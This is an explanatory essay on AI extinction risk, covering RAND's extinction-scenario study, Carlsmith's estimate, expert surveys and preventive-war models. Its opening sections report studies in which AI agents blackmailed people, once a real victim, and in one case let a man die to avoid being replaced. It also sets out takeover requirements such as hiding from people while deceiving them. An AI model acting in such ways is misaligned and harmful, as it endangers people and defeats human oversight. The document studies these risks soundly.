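When an agent playing a villain has a real email account, the blackmail it sends is real, and the role-playing makes no difference to the person who receives it. It does matter for predicting what the agent will do later, because a role depends on its setting. An agent that turns ruthless in a story about corporate betrayal may be harmless in the next conversation, whereas a machine working towards human extinction would have to keep that aim through months of unrelated work.

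### Harmful means and settled aims

The strongest finding is that some systems will use harmful means to reach a goal people gave them, or to protect a value they acquired in training. They have done this in simulations and, at Hugging Face, against a real victim. The evidence has changed more on this part of the theory than on any other. The finding has limits, since the behaviour varies widely between models and responds to both training and clear instructions.

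None of these studies found a system that wanted people dead as an end in itself or was working towards humanity's elimination. Even in the lethal scenario, the man's death was a way to prevent a replacement. The blackmail that occurred without an assigned goal is the best hint of a motive that developers didn't intend, but wanting to keep running is very different from planning to kill everyone.

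How reassuring this is depends on how likely the studies were to detect a settled aim of eliminating people. If a system with that aim would reveal it in half of all test programmes like these, someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the system had it should now put the chance at about 5 percent. If the system would always hide the aim until it was strong enough to act, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. We can't tell from the studies which assumption is right.

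A machine could cause a catastrophe without having such an aim. People could give a powerful agent an open-ended task, and how it treated anyone in its way would then matter more than whether it had chosen the task.

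## Could a machine that wanted to kill everyone do it, and how likely do experts think it is?

De Garis never described how an artilect would exterminate people. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to describe how AI could do it in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They examined only whether a machine could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

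They took three familiar dangers and worked out what each would need to do to kill literally everyone. This is a demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team reached a different verdict on each danger:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this means. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive.
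- **Engineered disease.** They couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the machine would have to reach them afterwards.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Faster climate change of the ordinary kind would leave some places habitable. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

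In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls the heating scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while staying hidden, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build a machine with all four, perhaps without intending to. The last requirement, which Butler noticed in 1863, protects humanity only until robots can run the mines, power stations and chip factories without people.

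The first requirement is more doubtful. The RAND team argues that nobody could heat the planet this much by accident, because it would mean hiding the work from people who could stop it. But a machine that already controlled the world would not need to hide, and might overheat the planet simply by running its industry. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody intends to kill humanity. Robots take over nearly all work and become the main consumers too, solar panels on farmland become more profitable than crops, and most people starve. The scenario shows why a machine that is merely indifferent to people might not need to meet RAND's first requirement, though it is not evidence that these events will happen.

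### Means the analysts did not consider

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objects that a superintelligence has no reason to limit itself to three means that human analysts thought of. It also argues that the machine could take control first and kill people later, at whatever pace it chose. Taking control might not require many deaths. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

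The argument about control is the stronger of the two, because it requires the machine only to defeat people, not to kill them all. The Dutch example gives it limited support, because the Dutch surrendered expecting to live under occupation and would have had much less reason to give up if they had expected to be exterminated. A machine could hide its intentions. But once it had control, it would no longer have a reason to kill people pre-emptively, so this route to extinction depends more heavily on the machine needing what people need, or wanting them dead for some other reason.

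The argument about unknown means is very hard to test, because no list of means, however long, can show that there isn't another one. An analyst in 1900 who listed the ways to destroy a city in a second would have left out the atomic bomb, so it is reasonable to raise the possibility. But the same objection would apply to any study that failed to find a means, so we can't use it to judge how likely one is to exist. A commenter on the Observatory's reply asked for one concrete counterexample, but the public may never see a convincing one, because anyone who found it would have good reason not to publish it. The Observatory concedes that calculation could do little to prove or disprove its scenario.

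Researchers can test parts of the claim. Whatever method a machine used, it would need energy, equipment and a way to reach remote survivors, so researchers can measure how well AI systems run factories and power supplies without people. They can also study how often AI systems working in harmless fields find methods that specialists overlooked. In one small example, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate that their testers hadn't intended. Such tests would show which of the obstacles RAND identified are shrinking, but not what a far more intelligent machine would invent.

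A single good scenario would refute RAND's hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. The team looked at each danger mostly by itself, although they say a capable enemy might combine several, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Their study supports the claim that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, but it doesn't put an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

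### Carlsmith's six premises

The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on what a machine could do and on everything else that would have to happen. Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate it in his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would get them. He estimated the probability that each of six premises would come true by 2070 if the earlier ones did.

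| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
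| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Neither number is a probability of extinction, because the premises could all be true without anyone dying. If half of these catastrophes ended in extinction, the risk of extinction under the original estimate would be about 2.6 percent.

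Changing the probability of one premise changes the total in proportion. If the third premise is 80 percent likely instead of 40, the total doubles to 10.3 percent, and if the fifth is only 4 percent likely, the total falls to 0.5 percent. Someone who is now almost sure that such systems can be built might raise the first premise to 95 percent, which raises the total only to 7.5 percent. Small changes matter much more when they all go the same way. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8 percent. Such changes will often go together, because a person who thinks AI is hard to align will probably also expect more accidents and a weaker response to them.

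Yudkowsky calls one danger of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". Dividing an event into many steps can make it look unlikely, because people hesitate to put any step close to 100 percent. Ten steps at 80 percent each give only 11 percent overall. People may also judge a later step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. The fifth premise, for example, applies only if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, which would mean safeguards had failed badly. But that damage might frighten governments into acting, which would make the fifth premise less likely. A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways to reach the same catastrophe.

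The bias can also go the other way. Suppose humanity survives only if six things all go right, and we give each an 80 percent chance. We then get a 26 percent chance of survival and a 74 percent chance of disaster. Carlsmith's multiplication is valid because he asked for each probability assuming the earlier premises were true, but that doesn't make the individual estimates reliable. Among the reviewers of his report, Soares put the overall probability above 77 percent and Thorstad put it at 0.00002 percent, nearly four million times lower.

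### What researchers and forecasters say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its best-known question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), it asks how likely it is that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023, the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

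AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 responses. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent.

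The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion may have changed much less than the median suggests. Many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent because people like round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents answered 10 percent or more. If about 15 of them had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10 percent.

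*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a Scientific American critique of the 2023 survey, reports the complaint that speculation about the distant future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. This complaint is about what people pay attention to and doesn't show that the estimates are too high. AI Impacts defends its method in its *FAQ*, arguing that four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the other.

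But the version that got 10 percent covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, while the general question covered any catastrophe caused by AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have changed the median as much as the passage of time did.

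Forecasting tournaments use more precise questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The organizers asked them about extinction itself, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The two groups still disagreed widely after months of argument.

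The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel on AI. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

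| Asked | Who answered | Event caused by AI | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

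Forecasters in the tournament also rated mass death from AI as several times more likely than extinction. The AI experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, four times their figure for extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13 percent, between five and six times their extinction figure. If similar ratios held for the 2026 panel, its 10 percent would correspond to an extinction risk of around 2 percent, though the panel didn't report such a figure.

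Individual researchers have recently given much higher numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, said in a September 2026 interview that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

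These estimates are further apart than they look because they cover different periods. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hinton's 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year. That is roughly 200 times higher than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100, which is about 0.005 percent a year.

### Why the numbers differ

Experts disagree partly because they are estimating the probability of different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the industry often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but some mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which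 is a warning about disempowerment, although the headline refers to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a probability means little without a time span and assumptions.

"Catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if the world carried on as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome included a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, which a severe cyberattack could cause without killing anyone.

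The estimates also cover different causes. Critch and Tsimerman distinguish AI-related extinctions that nobody intends from those intended by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. AI Impacts' general question covers all five types, so a respondent who worries mainly about a terrorist using AI to design a disease could answer 10 percent without fearing misaligned machines. Carlsmith's estimate covers only systems that seek power in ways people didn't intend. The general survey figure is therefore not an estimate of the probability that a machine will choose to eliminate humanity.

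Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question. Self-selection is a milder problem in AI Impacts' surveys, where nine in ten of the invited researchers didn't reply. Portfolio notes that the survey probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on. We don't know whether the missing answers would raise or lower the median.

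People who agree about the event can still reason from different starting points. Many sceptics start from humanity's record of surviving every previous technology, and argue that extinction would require an extraordinary series of failures. People who are more worried often start from the machine, and argue that nothing in that record resembles a competitor more intelligent than people. Members of the 2026 panel also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

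Discussion does not reliably resolve this disagreement. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, published in 2024, 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics spent weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent among the worried participants and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The two groups found few questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates much closer.

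### A degree of belief

Each number in this debate is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly somebody expects an event after weighing arguments and comparisons. An insurer can base a driver's 5 percent chance of an accident this year on the records of many similar drivers, but there are no such records for superintelligence, because nobody has built one. Averaging a thousand people's beliefs doesn't turn them into a frequency, particularly if those people share the same sources and blind spots.

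*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about this debate and probably earlier surveys, so their agreement with the researchers AI Impacts surveyed isn't independent confirmation.

A degree of belief can still be better or worse supported. Researchers can check whether it is consistent with the person's other beliefs, and whether that person forecasts well on questions that have answers. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey did badly on the first check. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

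On the second check, both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' confidence about how fast AI will develop, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would also depend on what goals the machines had and how people responded.

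If humanity survives to 2100, we will still have learned little about whose forecast was right, and if it dies out, nobody will be left to check. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10 percent while the other puts it at 0.38 percent. The first then gives survival a 90 percent chance and the second 99.62 percent, so if humanity survives, our trust should shift only from 50–50 to about 47–53 in favor of the second.

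## Would fear of such a machine lead people or states to war?

De Garis expected humanity to divide about evenly between Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who would kill to stop them. Opinion doesn't look evenly divided. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI ever, or none until developers could prove it safe and controllable, while only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute's position may have biased the wording, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

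Most of the 64 percent may not be Terrans, though. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from the same month, calls for a ban that would end once scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it, whereas a Terran wants a permanent ban. The signatories also came from opposite political camps and included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Civil wars usually need sides that already have territory, a party or an army, and the opponents of superintelligence have none of these.

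Not all the builders talk like Cosmists either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with that call.

There has been some violence, but by individuals. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction by AI. De Garis predicted that the war would begin with assassinations and arson, but one such attack is weak evidence that the later stages will follow, because lone attackers have targeted people in many political disputes that never became civil wars.

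The protest groups Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly reject violence. Burning down one laboratory would also do little to stop an industry with sites in many countries. But someone who rejects private violence may still want governments to enforce a ban, and governments ultimately back their rules with force. The more serious danger of war therefore comes from states.

### Why a state might attack early

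The commitment problem that Goldstein described between people and machines can also lead one state to attack another. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two states share something worth 1 in every period, and one of them is building a superintelligence. The other could attack now. It would have a 0.5 chance of winning, and the winner would keep everything from then on. War would do lasting damage that costs the attacker 0.2 in every period, so it would get 0.3 a period on average. If it values each period at 0.9 of the one before, war is worth

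(0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3

If the rival is about to become unbeatable, it will leave the other state nothing from the next period on. The most it can offer for peace is everything in the current period, which is worth 1, so the other state attacks. A share of 0.3 in every period would be enough to prevent the attack, but the rival would have no reason to keep giving up that share once it was unbeatable.

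The shift in power may not happen, however. Let *q* be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, the state can still get 3 from the next period on by fighting, or by making a deal that reflects its strength. Peace is then worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2.7(1 − *q*)

and war pays only if *q* is greater than about 0.26.

That threshold holds only if the rival hands over everything it can now, which governments rarely do. If the state gets only half of the stakes in the current period, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and a government could rationally start a war over a shift it considers very unlikely.

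How much the rival could take after the shift matters just as much. Suppose the state expects to keep a share *v* in every later period. Even if the shift is certain, peace is then worth up to 1 + 9*v*, and war is the worse choice if *v* is greater than about 0.22. A state can fall far behind and still have no reason to fight, as long as its rival can't take most of what it has.

Nuclear weapons change the result more than anything else. If retaliation raises the losses from war to 0.45 a period, war is worth only 0.5, while peace is worth up to 1 even if the rival is certain to become unbeatable. Even if the rival makes no concessions and the state gets only its present half, war is no better than peace in this example.

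The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that an argument for or against war has to establish how likely the shift is, how much the loser would lose, and how much the attacker would suffer in a war. In the model, the attacker either wins or loses outright, which leaves out the important possibility that a raid on a rival's data centres might only delay the shift.

### Would a race provoke an attack?

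*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the clearest case that fear of such a machine would lead to war. It addresses people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does, and it borrows two of their assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

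If China understands this too, it has to see an American project as a threat to its survival, particularly because the machine might make Chinese nuclear retaliation impossible. It could decide that attacking American data centres and chip factories was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman call this a pre-emptive attack, but by the definitions used here it is preventive. They suggest that China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

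They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals haven't realized what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing to build it, and the United States has no reason to race against them.
- It hides the project. They doubt that it could, because energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would give the project away.
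- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning the race themselves. But then the race must be so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

If rivals can steal the work by spying, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence, in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. That is only modest evidence, because players in a war game don't suffer real retaliation.

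Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against its intended target, since anyone who believes both assumptions can't also believe that a race would be safe. But they adopt the assumptions without defending them, so we can't use the argument to judge how likely war is. Hoping to keep a war limited is also a gamble, because an attacker would have to trust a nuclear power to accept the destruction of its most important industry without responding in kind.

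### Would a lead be decisive?

James Fearon, whose bargaining model Goldstein adapted, rejects the first assumption in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that to dominate a nuclear power, a state would need to destroy all the other's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or build an almost perfect defence against them.

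The surprise attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of parts would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose the target has 50 launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 50 is about 61 percent. The target could also add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks.

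A perfect missile defence might not be enough either. Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance, as criminals already smuggle drugs. He argues that the stronger side tended to win wars before nuclear weapons, but that a crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

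If he is right, a nuclear power that fell behind would keep much more than the 22 percent that made war pointless in Powell's model, and it would have little reason to attack. This argument applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Most countries have none, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from them, but they are also the least able to attack an American or Chinese programme.

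Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident about what a superintelligence couldn't do. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a machine whose abilities we can't conceive of. Rendall et al. reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that people who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

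Like the earlier argument about unknown means of extinction, this is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't let us estimate the chance that nuclear deterrence would fail. Fearon does name one ability that would defeat his countermeasures, reliable control over the minds of leaders and officers, but he considers it fanciful.

He also concedes that AI could make a first strike more promising until the other side improved its defences. He thinks a planned attack in that period is unlikely, but that a crisis could become more dangerous if each side feared the other might strike first.

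### What leaders believe

A state could attack to stop a weapon that would never have worked. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast it advances. Their beliefs also matter in Powell's model, since a government can only act on its own estimate of *q*.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Mueller's colleagues Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios in which states might fight over AGI. They judged war unlikely and concluded that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

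The later version of their working paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still says that war is unlikely, but its finding about monopolies now concerns "preventive attacks" rather than preventive war. The change matters because a state can sabotage a laboratory or hack a data centre without starting a war, so attacks could be much more likely than war.

According to the later version, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. The RAND analysis considers four factors: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Powell's model covers the first three directly,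 and the fourth affects what a state can expect from peace.

Powell's model suggests why a state with a monopoly on AGI might attack, even though it has the least to fear. Suppose AGI raises its owner's chance of winning to 0.9 and cuts its losses from war to 0.05 a period. War is then worth 8.5. If the owner waits and its rival catches up, it gets at most 1 now and perhaps half the stakes in each later period, or 5.5 in total, so it does better by attacking while it is ahead. But if the rival's nuclear weapons keep the losses at 0.45, war is worth only 4.5, and the owner should wait. The danger therefore depends on whether AGI would protect its owner from retaliation, which Fearon doubts.

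This would also reverse de Garis's story, since the attacker would already have the machine and want to keep it from everyone else.

RAND has also promoted an article called *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Burdette and Mueller wrote it with two others, so it repeats their view rather than independently confirming it.

In a series of RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response from the American government, one that would have bypassed its normal procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). "Aggressive" needn't mean military, but the exercises support the claim that beliefs about a first-mover advantage affect policy.

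Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that leaders would attack. Many leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless.

But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government might take such a risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

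The danger might therefore grow suddenly. In Powell's first example, a government would keep the peace if it put the chance of a decisive shift at 5 percent, but would attack if it put the chance at 50 percent. A single convincing demonstration could move its estimate that far, though by then it might have too little time to plan an attack, or the rival might already be too strong. Import AI warns that advisers who convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may also make an attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant isn't safe either. Rendall and colleagues warn that complacent leaders may also underestimate the danger of losing control of the machine.

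Two other contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a fast race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might reduce the risk. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes developers cut corners. Openness would help prevent a war caused by mistaken fears, but not one caused by justified fears, since the states in Powell's model know all the odds and still fight.

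### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, although President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race between the two countries. The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

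Mueller suggests that China may prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. If so, it would want to spy on their laboratories rather than bomb them. But much of this evidence comes from public behaviour, and a serious secret programme would be designed to leave little trace. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was.

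A war might start over something else and come to involve AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Mueller adds that either side might attack the other's AI industry during such a war just to weaken its enemy. An attack on data centres therefore wouldn't prove that anyone had gone to war out of fear of superintelligence.

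### Can the leader promise restraint?

If a rival is considering an attack because it fears domination, the leading state could promise not to dominate it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. They call using AI to threaten another country's survival "trampling".

Even without a promise, a rival has reason to doubt that the United States will trample it. For that to happen, a decisive advantage must be possible, the United States must be about to get one, and it must want to trample the rival. Suppose the rival gives each condition a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of being trampled is then about 34 percent, which is above the 26 percent at which war becomes worthwhile in Powell's first example. The United States could prevent a war without winning the rival's full trust.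 If it lowered the chance of the third condition to 50 percent, the total would fall to about 25 percent, just below the threshold.

But Patell and Guest identify two serious problems. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a promise that binds the United States today may not bind it once it is far more powerful. An aggressive government could, for example, make a public pledge, wait until it has the advantage, then break the pledge and accept the damage to its reputation. The second, the type-shift problem, is that even an honest promise may fail to reassure because intentions can change. New leaders may take office, or the old ones may grow more ambitious when they see what they could achieve.

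Patell and Guest consider two kinds of remedy. Costly signals, such as a public pledge that leaders would suffer for breaking, show what a state intends or give it a reason to keep its word. "Foreclosure guarantees" would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Their ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules an AI follows, and using hardware to prevent it from having certain abilities. A rule inside an American AI would reassure China only if China could check it and the United States couldn't secretly remove it. Patell and Guest admit that their measures would probably not be enough if rivals were sure that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

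Another problem with promises by companies alone would be that rivals may not see the companies as independent of their government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

A state can also make itself harder to dominate instead of relying on a rival's promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race. In Powell's model, this would raise the share the state expects to keep after a shift in power, giving it less reason to attack. But a rival might see some of these preparations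 as an attempt to become invulnerable, and feel less safe.

### Fear of the rival and fear of the machine

The discussion so far has concerned fear of a rival who controls the machine. A state with that fear wants to stop only the rival's programme. It has strong reason to continue its own, since an attack would also give it time to catch up or pull ahead.

A state that fears extinction should worry about its own programme too. An uncontrollable machine would be just as dangerous if Americans built it, so it would make little sense for the United States to bomb Chinese data centres while expanding its own. The least harmful first step would be to stop its own work, which would remove one source of the danger without killing anyone and make its warnings to others more believable.

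Leaders might also have mixed motives. They might believe that their own engineers would keep a superintelligence under control and that a rival's engineers wouldn't. They could then attack the rival out of fear of extinction while continuing their own programme. To find out whether that fear was sincere, one would have to ask what evidence of danger would make them stop their own work.

Promises also matter less if the fear is of the machine itself. Even a perfect guarantee from the United States that it would never use a superintelligence against anyone would not protect China from a machine the United States couldn't control.

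Deterrence might also fail to stop a government that fears extinction from attacking, even where it would restrain one that fears domination. A government that fears domination can decide that life under a stronger rival is better than nuclear war, but one that is certain a machine will kill everyone has nothing to lose from retaliation. However, the machine would kill the rival's leaders too, so they have a reason to stop building it voluntarily if anyone can convince them of the danger. That argument is unlikely to persuade a state that expects to dominate the others.

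A government that fears both the machine and a rival may act on its fear of the rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who think that building a superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control and ending humanity, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. If these leaders regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will build the machine because that seems less risky.

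The result depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose a Chinese machine would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. American leaders should hold back if they consider extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. During the Second World War, some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite ranking.

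Fearon writes that if AI could really give its owner godlike powers, it would be rational to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get those powers first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them. Fear of domination can therefore turn people against their own country's programme as well as foreign ones. Fearon uses this argument to show where unlimited speculation leads, and doesn't recommend it as a policy.

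Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race, taken together, make mutual restraint each state's first choice. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should therefore hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. (The printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did.)

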